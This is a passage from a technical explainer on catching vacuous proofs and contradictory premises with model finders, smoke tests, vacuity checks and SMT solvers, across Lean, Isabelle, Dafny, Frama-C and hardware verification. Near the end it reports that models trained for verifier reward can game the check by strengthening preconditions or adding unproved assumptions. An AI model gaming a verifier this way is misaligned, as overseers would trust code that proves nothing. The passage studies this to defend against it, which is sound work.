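2. Prove in B the translation of every axiom of A.
3. Suppose A contained a proof of False. Translating it step by step would produce a proof of False in B.
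4. So if B is consistent, A is too.

The classic example comes from geometry, where mathematicians tried for centuries to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. The postulate implies that through a point not on a given line, exactly one line never meets the given one. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami used Euclidean geometry to build a model in which the postulate is false. In this model, a "point" is a point inside a fixed circle, and a "line" is a chord of the circle. With a suitable definition of distance, the other axioms hold, but through a point not on a given chord, many chords never meet the given one. So if Euclidean geometry is consistent, adding the denial of the parallel postulate to the other axioms leads to no contradiction.

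The same method can test the axioms of a Lean file. Suppose a file declares an unspecified sequence and assumes that it increases:

```
axiom s : ℕ → ℕ
axiom s_increasing : ∀ n, s n < s (n + 1)
```

A reviewer can turn the axioms into the fields of a structure and construct a member:

```
structure Increasing where
  s : ℕ → ℕ
  increasing : ∀ n, s n < s (n + 1)

def counting : Increasing where
  s n := n
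  increasing n := Nat.lt_add_one n
```

The member `counting` interprets `s` as the sequence 0, 1, 2, …. In any proof that uses the two axioms, a reader could replace `s` with this sequence and `s_increasing` with the library theorem. This would turn a proof of False from the axioms into a proof of False in Lean without them. Adding the axioms therefore cannot introduce a contradiction if Lean is consistent, and Lean's consistency rests on that of set theory.

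An interpretation can also work where no witness theorem is possible. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. In the late 1930s Gödel showed that if set theory is consistent, it remains consistent when this hypothesis is added. His proof describes a restricted universe of sets in which all the usual axioms and the continuum hypothesis hold. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed the same for the hypothesis's negation.

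Lean's standard axioms don't prove or refute the continuum hypothesis either. If a Lean theorem assumes it, the refutation test will never derive False from that assumption. A witness theorem is also impossible, because it would have to prove the continuum hypothesis. Evidence that the assumption is consistent with the axioms has to come from an argument outside Lean, like Gödel's.

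## Machine search for models and countermodels

A model finder is a program that looks for a structure in which all the premises of a theorem are true. If it finds one, the premises are consistent, and the user doesn't have to construct a witness by hand. The same program can look for a countermodel, a structure in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Most model finders search only finite structures and start with the smallest.

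Proof assistants include countermodel finders mainly to stop users from trying to prove false statements. Blanchette and Nipkow's *Nitpick* (2010) reports anecdotal evidence that most "theorems" first entered into a proof assistant do not hold, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption.

### Searching one size at a time

Suppose a theorem about a tournament has two hypotheses:

- Every player beats someone.
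- If x beats y, then y does not beat x.

A typical model finder works as follows:

1. Fix the number of players, starting with one.
2. Create a true-or-false variable for each ordered pair of players. For example, b₁₂ means that player 1 beats player 2. With n players there are n² variables.
3. Write out the hypotheses for these players. With two players, "player 1 beats someone" becomes "b₁₁ or b₁₂".
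4. Give the resulting formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true.
5. If the solver finds such values, translate them back into a tournament. If none exist, add a player and start again.

This example is small enough to solve by hand. With one player, b₁₁ must be true because the player has to beat someone, but the ban on mutual wins then requires b₁₁ to be false, so there is no model. With two players, neither can beat themselves, so each has to beat the other, which the ban also rules out.

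With three players there is a solution in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, as in rock, paper, scissors. The hypotheses are therefore consistent, although the search found no solution with one or two players.

Suppose the theorem concludes that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. To look for a countermodel, the finder adds the negation of this conclusion to the hypotheses. The three-player cycle satisfies the enlarged set, since 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3 but 1 does not beat 3, so the theorem is false.

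Trying every combination of values soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows. Three players give 512 combinations, and ten give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. SAT solvers skip most of them by working out the consequences of each choice, much as the argument for two players did.

### Nitpick and Kodkod

Nitpick is a model finder for the proof assistant Isabelle. This input tests the tournament hypotheses:

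```
lemma
  fixes beats :: "'a ⇒ 'a ⇒ bool"
  assumes "∀x. ∃y. beats x y"
    and "∀x y. beats x y ⟶ ¬ beats y x"
  shows False
  nitpick
  oops
```

Here `'a` stands for an arbitrary type, and `oops` abandons the proof. The refutation test would give the same statement to a prover, but Nitpick tries to disprove it. A structure is a counterexample to the claim that some hypotheses imply `False` exactly when it satisfies all the hypotheses. *Picking Nits*, the tool's user guide (Blanchette, 2025), recommends using `False` this way to check a set of axioms while developing it. By default, Nitpick tries sizes 1 to 10 and stops after 30 seconds.

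Nitpick leaves most of the translation to Kodkod, a model finder from MIT whose logic deals with relations, which are sets of pairs, triples and so on. For example, Nitpick represents a function from a two-element type to a three-element type as a set drawn from six possible pairs, with an added condition that each input appears in exactly one pair. Kodkod then creates a true-or-false variable for each possible pair.

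In one of Blanchette and Nipkow's examples, Kodkod must place 30 pigeons in 29 holes with no two in the same hole. This takes 870 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and Kodkod shows in less than a second that it is impossible. It is this fast because it uses symmetry breaking, which avoids checking solutions that differ only in the names of the objects. In the tournament, for instance, reversing the cycle gives the same solution with two players renamed.

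Searching over functions is slow because there are so many of them. There are 46,656 functions from a six-element type to another six-element type. In an example from Blanchette's guide, Nitpick ran out of time after three of the ten sizes when it had to consider every such function. When it considered only six of the 46,656, it found the error in about three seconds. The guide warns that restricting the search this way can also make Nitpick miss counterexamples.

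Several types of unknown size cause a similar problem, since four types with ten possible sizes each give 10,000 combinations. A countermodel often remains a countermodel when the types grow, so Nitpick can enlarge all of them together and try only ten combinations. For the claim that every one-to-one function reaches every possible output, this would miss every countermodel. The claim is true between finite sets of equal size, but a function from a one-element set to a two-element set refutes it.

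Some model finders work without a SAT solver. Mace4, a well-known tool for first-order logic, searches the possible structures directly, as Cruanes and Blanchette (2016) explain in *Extending Nunchaku to Dependent Type Theory*. It fills in the function and relation tables one entry at a time and backtracks when an entry violates a premise.

Nitpick works especially well on finite combinatorial problems, according to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of the proof assistant. It is also useful for studying logics, where the question is often whether one principle follows from others. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), on the logic of obligation, reports that Nitpick found 40 models and countermodels in 15 seconds, all of them correct.

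*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) recommends using Isabelle to run a prover, a model search and a countermodel search on the same statement simultaneously, because a reviewer rarely knows in advance whether the statement is provable, false or vacuous.

### Premises that hold only in infinite structures

If we add a third hypothesis to the tournament, that x beats z whenever x beats y and y beats z, then no finite tournament satisfies all three. If we start with any player and repeatedly move to someone the current player beats, some player must eventually come up twice. By the new hypothesis, that player beats themselves, which the ban on mutual wins rules out.

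But the hypotheses are consistent. Let the players be the natural numbers, and let x beat y when x < y. Every number is less than some other number, and the remaining two hypotheses are familiar facts about "less than".

If the hypotheses have only infinite models, Nitpick would try sizes 1 to 10 and report that it found no counterexample. It would report the same for contradictory hypotheses, and raising the size limit wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Blanchette's guide treats a failure to find a model as an indication that the axioms might be unsatisfiable, but these hypotheses are satisfiable. A prover would also fail to derive False, so someone has to supply an infinite example to settle the question.

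Many theorems are about the natural numbers, so every structure of interest is infinite. Nitpick approximates the natural numbers by the numbers from 0 to K − 1, for some limit K, and a single "unknown" value for the rest. If K is 5, then 3 + 4 is unknown. Statements can also be true, false, or unknown.

This works badly for hypotheses that begin with "for every natural number n". A small n that violates the hypothesis shows that it is false, but if every small n satisfies it, its truth usually remains unknown because a larger n might violate it. Blanchette and Nipkow conclude that Nitpick generally cannot soundly disprove a theorem with such a hypothesis. As a fallback, Nitpick checks only the numbers below K and labels the result "potentially spurious".

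The guide illustrates this with the following statement, in which `Suc n` means n + 1:

```
lemma "∀n. Suc n ≠ n ⟹ P"
```

The hypothesis is true and P can be any proposition, so the theorem fails when P is false. Nitpick finds this countermodel using the numbers from 0 to 49, but labels it potentially spurious because it cannot rule out that some number from 50 upward equals its own successor.

The countermodel was correct in this case, but the warning is justified. Suppose a theorem assumes that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. The expression is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681 = 41², so the assumption is false and the theorem is vacuous. A search that checked the assumption only below 40 would wrongly report a model.

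The repaired version of `algebra_56552`, the theorem about divisor sums, has a hypothesis of this kind. Its equation must hold for every positive n, so a tool like Nitpick could at best find a potentially spurious model.

A recursive definition also covers every natural number, but model finders can handle it soundly. Nunchaku, which Cruanes designed with Blanchette as a successor to Nitpick, does this by computing only the part of a function that it needs. When searching for an even number m other than zero, it returns m = 2, with a table that shows 0 and 2 as even and leaves most other numbers unknown. The missing entries do no harm because the definition of "even" determines them.

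To find a number whose factorial exceeds 100, Nunchaku can choose 5, whose factorial is 120. Computing that factorial requires the factorials of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Nunchaku adds conditions that force all of them into its partial table of factorial values. An arbitrary hypothesis gives no similar guarantee that a partial table can be completed, and Cruanes and Blanchette call the situation "hopeless" for arbitrary axioms and hypotheses.

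### What each outcome establishes

| Outcome of the search | Premises | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the premises | Consistent | Not vacuous, but possibly false |
| Countermodel | Consistent | False |
| No model up to size n, after a complete search | No model of size n or less; a larger or infinite one may exist | Undecided |
| Nothing found before time ran out | Undecided | Undecided |
| Potentially spurious model or countermodel | Undecided | Undecided |

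The first two rows apply only if the reported structure satisfies every premise. Nitpick labels a result "quasi genuine" when it may have ignored an axiom. This is a serious limitation for a consistency check, since the ignored axiom could be the one that causes the contradiction. Blanchette's guide describes a `debug` option that shows which axioms Nitpick considered.

Even a counterexample reported without qualification can be wrong. An Isabelle user, van Rijnswou, ran Nitpick on the claim that a times 1/b equals a/b when b isn't zero. Nitpick reported a counterexample with a = 2 and b = 2, although Isabelle had already accepted a proof. Stepan Holub traced the error to Nitpick's approximation of the rational numbers. In its small model, 2 times 1/2 was 1, but the fraction 2/2 had no value, so the two sides appeared to differ.

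Nitpick can also miss a simple counterexample. Another user, Stüber, tested the false claim that no list z equals the two-entry list a, a. Nitpick found no counterexample, although z can be that list. It did find one when the two entries could differ. Stüber was using a type that also allows infinite lists, and the problem didn't occur with the ordinary type of finite lists.

A reviewer can guard against false models by giving the reported structure to the proof assistant as a witness. The three-player tournament takes only a few lines in Lean:

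```
example : ∃ beats : Fin 3 → Fin 3 → Bool,
    (∀ x, ∃ y, beats x y) ∧
    (∀ x y, beats x y → ¬ beats y x) :=
  ⟨fun x y => y == x + 1, by decide⟩
```

Each player beats the next one, and the last beats the first because addition in `Fin 3` wraps around. `decide` would fail if the model finder's output were wrong, but no such check exists for a search that finds nothing.

### Random testing and discarded cases

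Random testing is a simpler way to look for counterexamples. A tool picks random values for the variables, evaluates the hypotheses and conclusion, and repeats. Isabelle's tool is Quickcheck, and Lean's is Plausible. Both work only on statements that a computer can evaluate, which excludes most hypotheses that quantify over all natural numbers.

The tool discards any random case that doesn't satisfy the hypotheses, because the theorem doesn't apply to it. When the hypotheses contradict each other, the tool discards every case. No test fails, so a careless report would show that the theorem passed, even if its conclusion were 2 + 2 = 5.

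A random testing tool can discard every case it generates even when a theorem's hypotheses are consistent. Suppose a theorem assumes x² + y² = z², and the tool picks x, y and z at random from the integers 1 to 100. Only 104 of the million combinations satisfy the equation, so if the tool tries 1,000 cases, there is about a 90% chance that it will discard all of them.

The useful figure is the number of test cases that satisfied the hypotheses. Even one such case is a witness that the hypotheses can all hold together. If there are none, the test gives no information about the conclusion, and the reviewer should look for a contradiction in the hypotheses. Plausible limits its retries and warns the user when it gives up.

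The test cases that satisfy a theorem's premises may also be too easy. Suppose a theorem assumes that a list of numbers is sorted. A random list of ten different numbers has about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of being sorted, whereas a list with one entry is always sorted. Most of the lists that meet the assumption will therefore be very short, and the theorem may fail only for longer ones. It is better to sort the random lists before the test, so that the tool discards none.

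Trying small values in order can also work better than trying random ones. There are only 125 ways to choose x, y and z from 1 to 5, and they include x = 3, y = 4, z = 5, which satisfies x² + y² = z². Isabelle's Quickcheck combines random and exhaustive testing with a third method, narrowing, which leaves parts of the input unspecified until the test requires them.

Quickcheck and Nitpick suit different problems. Cruanes and Blanchette recall that Nitpick did well on axioms for the C++ memory model, a heavily combinatorial problem. For a formal version of a Java-like language, it made more sense to write an executable specification and test it with Quickcheck.

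### Why Lean is harder

Lean's type system makes model finding harder than it is in Isabelle. In Isabelle, a model finder can choose a size for each type and then search for values. In Lean, a type can depend on a value. For example, `Fin n` has n elements, so its size is unknown until the search has chosen n, and a theorem may use `Fin n`, `Fin (n + 1)` and `Fin (2 * n)` together. Lean also allows empty types, which Isabelle does not.

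Cruanes and Blanchette proposed removing the values from the types and turning them into conditions. A vector of length n becomes an ordinary list with the condition that its length is n. A function that multiplies two matrices gains a precondition that their dimensions match. A type class becomes a collection of operations, and the tool adds the class's conditions to the problem as separate formulas. A contradiction in a class such as `NaiveField`, which requires 0 to have an inverse, would then prevent the tool from finding a model.

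Their proposal covered only some of Lean's types, and in 2016 they had not yet implemented it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote ten years later that adapting these techniques to dependent types remains challenging. They mention Chako, which connects Lean to Nunchaku, as recent progress.

Their own audit used a simpler checker, which looks for specific values that disprove a theorem. It reported 55 counterexamples among the 5,560 problems of *FormalMATH* and five among the 325 in ProverBench. These theorems are false, so they are not vacuous.

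### Use in automated proof search

AI provers can use the same tools to abandon early the attempts that cannot succeed. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, tested this on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a large correctness proof in Isabelle. A language model suggests proof steps and Isabelle carries them out. Quickcheck and Nitpick then look for counterexamples to the remaining goals, and the system drops any proof state for which they find one.

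For one theorem, about adding signed numbers in computer arithmetic, the model generated 8,445 candidate steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and counterexamples eliminated 52.3% of the rest. That left about 2,250 steps, roughly a quarter of the total.

The full system proved 77.6% of the theorems in the evaluation, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard automatic prover. The filter saved work, but He and colleagues found that it did not directly raise the success rate. The filter found an average of only 1.3 counterexamples per theorem, so the theorem about signed numbers was far from typical.

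The filter also revealed possible faults in the benchmark. The system failed to prove 241 theorems in one part of the benchmark, and 23 of those searches contained a state with a genuine counterexample. He and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's creators lost an essential assumption when they extracted the statements from the original proofs. This is plausible, but a bad proof step can also turn a true theorem into a false goal. Only a counterexample to the original statement would prove it false.

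If its search is sound, a filter that discards goals with countermodels never discards a goal with contradictory hypotheses, because such a goal has no countermodel. The prover can still prove the goal by explosion.

*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (Nagashima and Goc, 2026) uses counterexamples to choose auxiliary lemmas. The tool generates statements that might help with a difficult proof and checks whether the goal follows from each one. False statements could easily pass this check, because any goal follows from False. Quickcheck and Nitpick therefore look for counterexamples to the candidates that pass.

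One example concerns two functions that reverse a list. `rev2 xs` reverses the list `xs`, and `rev1 xs ys` reverses `xs` and puts the result in front of `ys`. The goal is to prove that `rev1 xs []` equals `rev2 xs`, where `[]` is the empty list. One false lemma, that `rev1 xs ys` equals `rev2 xs` for every `ys`, would prove the goal immediately by setting `ys` to `[]`. It fails when `xs` is empty and `ys` is `[1]`, because `rev1 xs ys` is then `[1]` and `rev2 xs` is `[]`. The correct lemma is that `rev1 xs ys` equals `rev2 xs` followed by `ys`.

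The tool must still prove every lemma that passes the filter. If Quickcheck and Nitpick miss a false lemma, the tool may waste time trying to prove it, but the finished proof cannot depend on it.

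## Preconditions that no program state satisfies

In a proof about code, the contradiction can be in the precondition, which the proof assumes is true. A program verifier checks code against a contract, which pairs the precondition with a postcondition that must hold when the code finishes. The verifier tries to prove that the code takes every state (the values of all the variables at one moment) satisfying the precondition to a state satisfying the postcondition.

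*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), which tests AI models on competition mathematics in the programming language Dafny, describes how Dafny's verifier does this. Let P be the precondition, s the code and Q the postcondition.

1. Dafny works backward from Q through s to find the weakest precondition, wp(s, Q). This is the exact condition on the starting state under which s finishes with Q true. If s adds 1 to x and Q is x > 5, for instance, the weakest precondition is x > 4.
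2. It forms the statement "P implies wp(s, Q)".
3. A solver looks for a starting state in which P is true and wp(s, Q) is false. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the code passes.

If no state satisfies P, the third step succeeds for any s and Q. This is the principle of explosion applied to program states instead of mathematical objects.

### A contract with a hidden contradiction

Here is a Dafny method that should return the largest entry of an array whose entries are in increasing order:

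```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires 0 < a.Length
  requires forall j, k ::
    0 <= j <= k < a.Length ==> a[j] < a[k]
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
}
```

The `requires` lines are the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The code is wrong, because the first entry of an increasing array is the smallest one. Dafny still accepts it because the second `requires` line allows j and k to be equal, and with j = k = 0 it becomes a[0] < a[0], which is never true. Writing either `j < k` or `a[j] <= a[k]` would fix the line.

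Each `requires` line can be satisfied alone, but no array satisfies both. The second holds only for an empty array, which has no entries to compare, and the first excludes empty arrays. The same code would therefore also pass verification with the postcondition `m == 42`.

With `j < k` in the precondition, Dafny rejects the code, and the author finds the second mistake. The method has to return `a[a.Length - 1]`.

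### Who notices the mistake

Any verified code that calls a method must prove the method's precondition, so a single caller can expose the contradiction:

```
method Main() {
  var a := new int[2];
  a[0], a[1] := 3, 8;
  var m := Largest(a);
}
```

Dafny reports that it cannot prove the precondition at the last line. It would give the same message if the precondition were satisfiable and the array were unsorted, so the programmer may look for the fault in the array instead of the precondition. The programmer may also be tempted to copy the failing condition into the caller's precondition. The caller then verifies too, but any code that calls it must prove the same impossible condition.

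An unsatisfiable precondition can go unnoticed in a function that no verified code calls, such as a program's entry point, a library's public function, or a function that nobody uses yet. Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues demonstrate this in *No Smoke without Fire* (2024) with Frama-C, a set of tools for analyzing C programs. Their example function returns x unchanged, but its specification requires both x < 0 and x > 0 and states that the result is 42. WP, Frama-C's program verifier, proves that the function meets this specification.

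The contradiction can also lie partly outside the contract, so a reviewer who read only the contract would miss it. In another of their examples, a function requires a constant A to be negative, while an axiom elsewhere in the file makes A at least 0.

Most benchmark tasks for AI-written code consist of one function and its helpers. In a larger program, a function's callers would expose an unsatisfiable precondition, but the main function in these tasks has no caller.

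### Premises in the middle of the code

A proof about code can have premises other than preconditions. Dafny's `assume` statement adds a condition at one point in the program without proof. Programmers use it as a placeholder while they work on a difficult proof, much as Lean users write `sorry`. If the condition contradicts what already holds at that point, everything after it on the same path passes verification.

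A loop invariant is a condition that holds when the loop begins and after every pass through it. The verifier has to prove both, and it then uses the invariant as a premise for the loop's body and the code that follows. If an invariant includes both i < n and i > n, the verifier can't prove that it holds when the loop begins, so it reports an error. But it still uses the invariant as a premise everywhere else, so it reports no other errors in the loop or after it. A programmer who sees only one error may think the work is almost finished. According to Blanchard and colleagues, unfinished loop specifications often introduce contradictions this way, which is a reason to test for them early.

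Calls to other functions add premises too. At each call, the verifier proves the called function's precondition and then assumes its postcondition. This is normally safe because the verifier checks the called function separately. But a function from an outside library may come with a contract and no code. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of `incr`, whose contract specifies both that the function adds 1 to a stored number and that it changes nothing. Because these contradict each other, the verifier accepts a program that starts with 0, calls `incr` and returns the number, even when the program's postcondition is that it returns 42.

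### Smoke tests

A smoke test inserts the claim `assert false` at some point in the code and runs the verifier. The claim should fail. If the verifier proves it, the premises at that point are contradictory, or no execution that respects them can get there. In `Largest`, the test looks like this:

```
{
  m := a[0];
  assert false;
}
```

Dafny proves the assertion from a[0] < a[0]. The smoke test applies the refutation test at one point in a program, where the premises include everything the code has established so far.

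The position of `assert false` can matter even in a method with one line of code. Solvers usually apply a "for all" condition only to expressions that already occur in the problem. No array entry appears in the method's code before `m := a[0]`, so an `assert false` placed before that line may fail even though the precondition is contradictory.

The user also has to remove the assertion afterward. After checking an assertion, a verifier uses it as a premise for the rest of the code, so a leftover `assert false` would make everything below it pass. Frama-C has a command, `check`, that tests a condition without adding it to the premises, and Frama-C's smoke tests work like `check \false`.

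Two widely used tools insert the tests automatically. Dafny translates programs into the intermediate language Boogie before calling the solver. Boogie's `/smoke` option, according to Debian's *boogie(1)* manual page, puts `assert false` in some places in the program and checks whether it is still provable. A second option limits the time for each attempt.

In Frama-C, the option is `-wp-smoke-tests`. A test at every line would be slow and mostly redundant, so WP chooses the places as follows:

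- The start of each function gets a test, which detects a contradictory precondition.
- The start of each loop gets one, which detects a contradictory invariant.
- The point after each function call gets one, because the called function's postcondition has just become a premise.
- Each branch of an `if` gets one, because the branch condition may contradict what came before.
- A run of plain assignments needs only one test at its beginning, since the program either reaches all of them or none.

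The largest trial Blanchard and colleagues describe was at the electronics company Thales, on a JavaCard virtual machine, which runs small programs on smart cards. The virtual machine had over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. WP generated 2,350 smoke tests, 363 of them for preconditions. The smoke tests added about 20 minutes to a proof run of over four hours. WP proved False in 37 tests, none of them for preconditions.

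Smoke tests had found more problems earlier in the project, when the engineers were still adding assumptions about which code to analyze. They also revealed contradictions among the axioms in WP's library, so the developers turned most of those axioms into proved theorems.

### Code that is meant to be unreachable

All 37 alarms in the JavaCard project were false ones. They came from code that the project's assumptions deliberately made unreachable. Careful programmers write such code on purpose. Blanchard and colleagues give an example with division, and this C function follows the same pattern:

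```
/*@ requires count > 0;
    ensures \result == total / count; */
int average(int total, int count) {
  if (count <= 0) {
    /*@ assert \false; */
    return -1;
  }
  return total / count;
}
```

The precondition already guarantees that `count` is positive, but the programmer checks anyway, in case unverified code calls the function. A smoke test inside the `if` would succeed because count > 0 and count ≤ 0 contradict each other. The programmer uses `assert \false` to mark the branch as intentionally unreachable. WP then proves that it is unreachable and leaves out the smoke test.

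A function that ends the whole program can also legitimately have the postcondition False, because it never returns to its caller. Code after the call is unreachable, and an alarm there is useful only if someone expected that code to run.

How seriously to take a successful smoke test therefore depends on where it succeeds. Success at the start of a function means that no input satisfies the precondition, and there is seldom a good reason for that. Success in one branch of an `if` often means only that the programmer added the branch as a precaution.

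A smoke test that finds no contradiction is only weak evidence that none exists. In the JavaCard project, WP's simpler analyses settled 31 of the 37 alarms, and the other six needed a solver. The solver found only one of the six with a limit of one second per test, but found them all with two seconds. Limits of three, five and ten seconds turned up nothing more, which is some reassurance for that project, but another program might need more time.

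Dafny can also detect contradictory premises without inserting anything. To prove a goal, the solver shows that the premises and the negated goal can't all be true, and it can report which of them it used. If it never used the negated goal, the premises alone are contradictory. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) builds on this for Dafny and Boogie, and reports modest overhead and no false positives in its warnings. The information about what the solver used also shows which premises no proof needed and which lines of code don't affect whether the contract holds.

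This method resembles the goal-independence test for Lean and can miss the same cases. In `Largest`, the solver might prove a goal without using the contradiction. Adding `assert false` forces it to search for a contradiction.

### Requests that never arrive

Hardware engineers met the problem early because they use model checkers, programs that examine every state a finite design can reach. If a broken wire or a careless assumption about the surrounding circuits prevents requests from ever occurring, the requirement "every request is eventually granted" holds vacuously.

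In the temporal logic that model checkers use, the requirement is AG(req → AF grant). AG means "in every reachable state", and AF means "eventually, whatever happens next". In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published an automatic test for requirements like this one:

1. Check the requirement in the usual way. Suppose the design passes.
2. Replace "AF grant" with False. The requirement becomes AG(req → False), which means that no request ever occurs.
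3. Check the new requirement. If the design passes again, the first result was vacuous.
4. If it fails, the model checker returns a run of the design in which a request occurs. Since the original requirement holds, the design grants that request.

The run in step 4 is the "interesting witness" that *LASA* describes for chip security. So if the model checker finishes, the second check yields either an alarm or a witness.

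Beer and colleagues covered only a limited class of requirements. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the idea to CTL*, a much larger temporal logic, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). Under their definition, a design satisfies a requirement vacuously if it satisfies the requirement and would still do so if some part of the requirement were replaced with any other formula.

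The tool can't try every replacement, but one is enough for a part that occurs only once. The tool replaces that part with True or False, whichever makes the requirement harder to satisfy. If the design still passes, it would pass with anything else in that place. For "AF grant" the harder choice is False, which gives Beer's test. For "req" it is True, which gives AG(AF grant), the requirement that grants keep coming whether or not there are requests.

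The second case makes the definition broad enough to cover a design that may be exactly what the engineers wanted. For example, a circuit that serves its users in a fixed rotation grants every request that occurs, but it would issue the same grants without any requests, so the result counts as vacuous. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman note that users value many vacuity reports highly and dismiss others as meaningless, and they propose ranking the reports by importance.

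Commercial tools now run a simpler version of the check. For each requirement of the form "if A, then B", JasperGold searches for a run in which A occurs. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) uses this search to identify vacuous proofs of requirements written by a language model. In an example from *LASA*, whenever a counter is above 1, it must be one lower at the next clock tick. If a fault keeps the counter at 0 or 1, the requirement holds only because the counter is never above 1, and *LASA* discards it.

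Some causes of vacuity in AI-written requirements are easy to fix. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists mismatched signal names alongside overly strict assumptions about the environment, and suggests returning vacuous requirements to a language model for repair. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) instead uses mutation testing, in which the tool plants faults in the design and rejects requirements that the faulty versions still satisfy. This also removes requirements that apply but are too weak to be useful.

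### Contracts written by language models

The best evidence on how often language models write preconditions that nothing satisfies comes from *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied contracts for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Five language models wrote contracts and proofs for 762 small tasks, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the results. Wang and colleagues then used Verus to try to prove each precondition equivalent to False. This succeeded for only about 0.1% of the accepted results, or at most ten. Those few are certainly defective, since Verus proved the contradiction, but the test could have missed others.

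A second check in the study makes it unlikely that many unsatisfiable preconditions went undetected. Wang and colleagues collected inputs that each task ought to allow, and had Verus try to prove that the model's precondition accepts them. An unsatisfiable precondition fails on every such input, even if the contradiction is too hard for the solver to find. To test the check, they made 394 satisfiable preconditions slightly too strict, and it caught 391 of them.

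Some of the contracts that came with the tasks had the same problem. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of the 762 as suspicious, and reviewers judged that 36 were probably defective. Six of the 36 were vacuous, meaning they either allowed no input or placed no restriction on the output.

Language models write weak postconditions more often than unsatisfiable preconditions. In Wang and colleagues' study, most of the contracts that failed the two tests for vacuity had a postcondition that is always true. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case when they reproduced an existing method for generating verified code with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition at all. The method did not prompt for postconditions. It put the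 expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. A smoke test at the start of these programs would not detect the missing postconditions, because the preconditions can still be satisfiable.

Contradictory preconditions could become more common if developers train models to satisfy a verifier. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, point out that a model can earn a reward for passing the verifier by strengthening a precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, or by adding an unproved assumption. Their training setup therefore rejects submissions that change the original contract or add assumptions. But if the original precondition is already unsatisfiable, a model can get any code verified without doing either, so the code passes both checks.

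## Contradictory premises in arguments translated from ordinary language

A company policy or a legal brief can contain contradictory premises, just as a Lean theorem can. Some AI systems check such texts by using a language model to translate the argument into logic and then a solver to test whether the conclusion follows. If the premises contradict each other, every conclusion passes the usual test.

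Developers use a solver because language models often read too much into a text. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models judged whether legal texts support given statements. When they answered directly, they often found support where the text left the question open. The widely used solver Z3, working from logical translations of the texts, found support less often.

### What the solver tests

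A typical pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model translates each premise into a logical formula.
2. It also translates the conclusion and adds its negation to the premises.
3. The solver looks for a structure in which all these formulas are true.
4. If no such structure exists, the solver answers `unsat`, for "unsatisfiable", and the pipeline reports that the conclusion follows.

The procedure matches the standard definition of validity. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which uses theorem provers to check language models' reasoning, counts a conclusion as valid if it is true under every interpretation that makes all the premises true. No interpretation makes contradictory premises all true, so every conclusion from them counts as valid.

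Take an argument with three premises. Badge holders may enter. Contractors may not enter. Ana is a contractor with a badge. Here they are in SMT-LIB, the input language of Z3, followed by a query:

```
(declare-sort Person 0)
(declare-const ana Person)
(declare-fun badge (Person) Bool)
(declare-fun contractor (Person) Bool)
(declare-fun mayEnter (Person) Bool)

(assert (forall ((p Person))
  (=> (badge p) (mayEnter p))))
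(assert (forall ((p Person))
  (=> (contractor p) (not (mayEnter p)))))
(assert (and (contractor ana) (badge ana)))

(assert (not (mayEnter ana)))
(check-sat)
```

The last `assert` is the negation of "Ana may enter". Z3 returns `unsat`, so the pipeline reports that Ana may enter. If the last `assert` is `(mayEnter ana)` instead, Z3 also returns `unsat`, and the pipeline reports that Ana may not enter. Because the premises contradict each other, the pipeline would also confirm any unrelated claim, such as that Ana owns the building.

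The fix is to delete the last `assert` and test the premises alone first. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, a family of language models trained to work with Z3, build this test into their definition of "follows". They distinguish four cases:

| Premises alone | With the conclusion | With its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unsat` | `unsat` | `unsat` | The premises contradict each other |
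| `sat` | `sat` | `unsat` | The conclusion follows |
| `sat` | `unsat` | `sat` | The premises rule the conclusion out |
| `sat` | `sat` | `sat` | The premises leave it open |

Z3 may also answer `unknown` or run out of time. A pipeline that treats either result as `sat` would let some contradictions through.

The advice to test the premises is older than language models. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), which is about detecting sabotaged compilers, recommends showing that a proof's premises are consistent before accepting the proof. It uses the model finder Mace4 to show this for its own three proofs.

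The test has to include the facts of the case as well as the general rules. The two rules about badges and contractors are consistent on their own, because both can hold if no contractor has a badge. A company could test only its rules, find no contradiction, and still get nonsensical answers about Ana.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's rules. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the service returns `IMPOSSIBLE` if the premises conflict with each other or if the policy contains a conflict. One example is a policy with the rules "All employees get vacation days" and "No employees get vacation days". In standard logic, these two rules contradict each other only once the text mentions an employee.

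### Three causes and their repairs

A solver can often list the premises it used to reach a contradiction. A reviewer can then compare those formulas with the original sentences to find out what went wrong.

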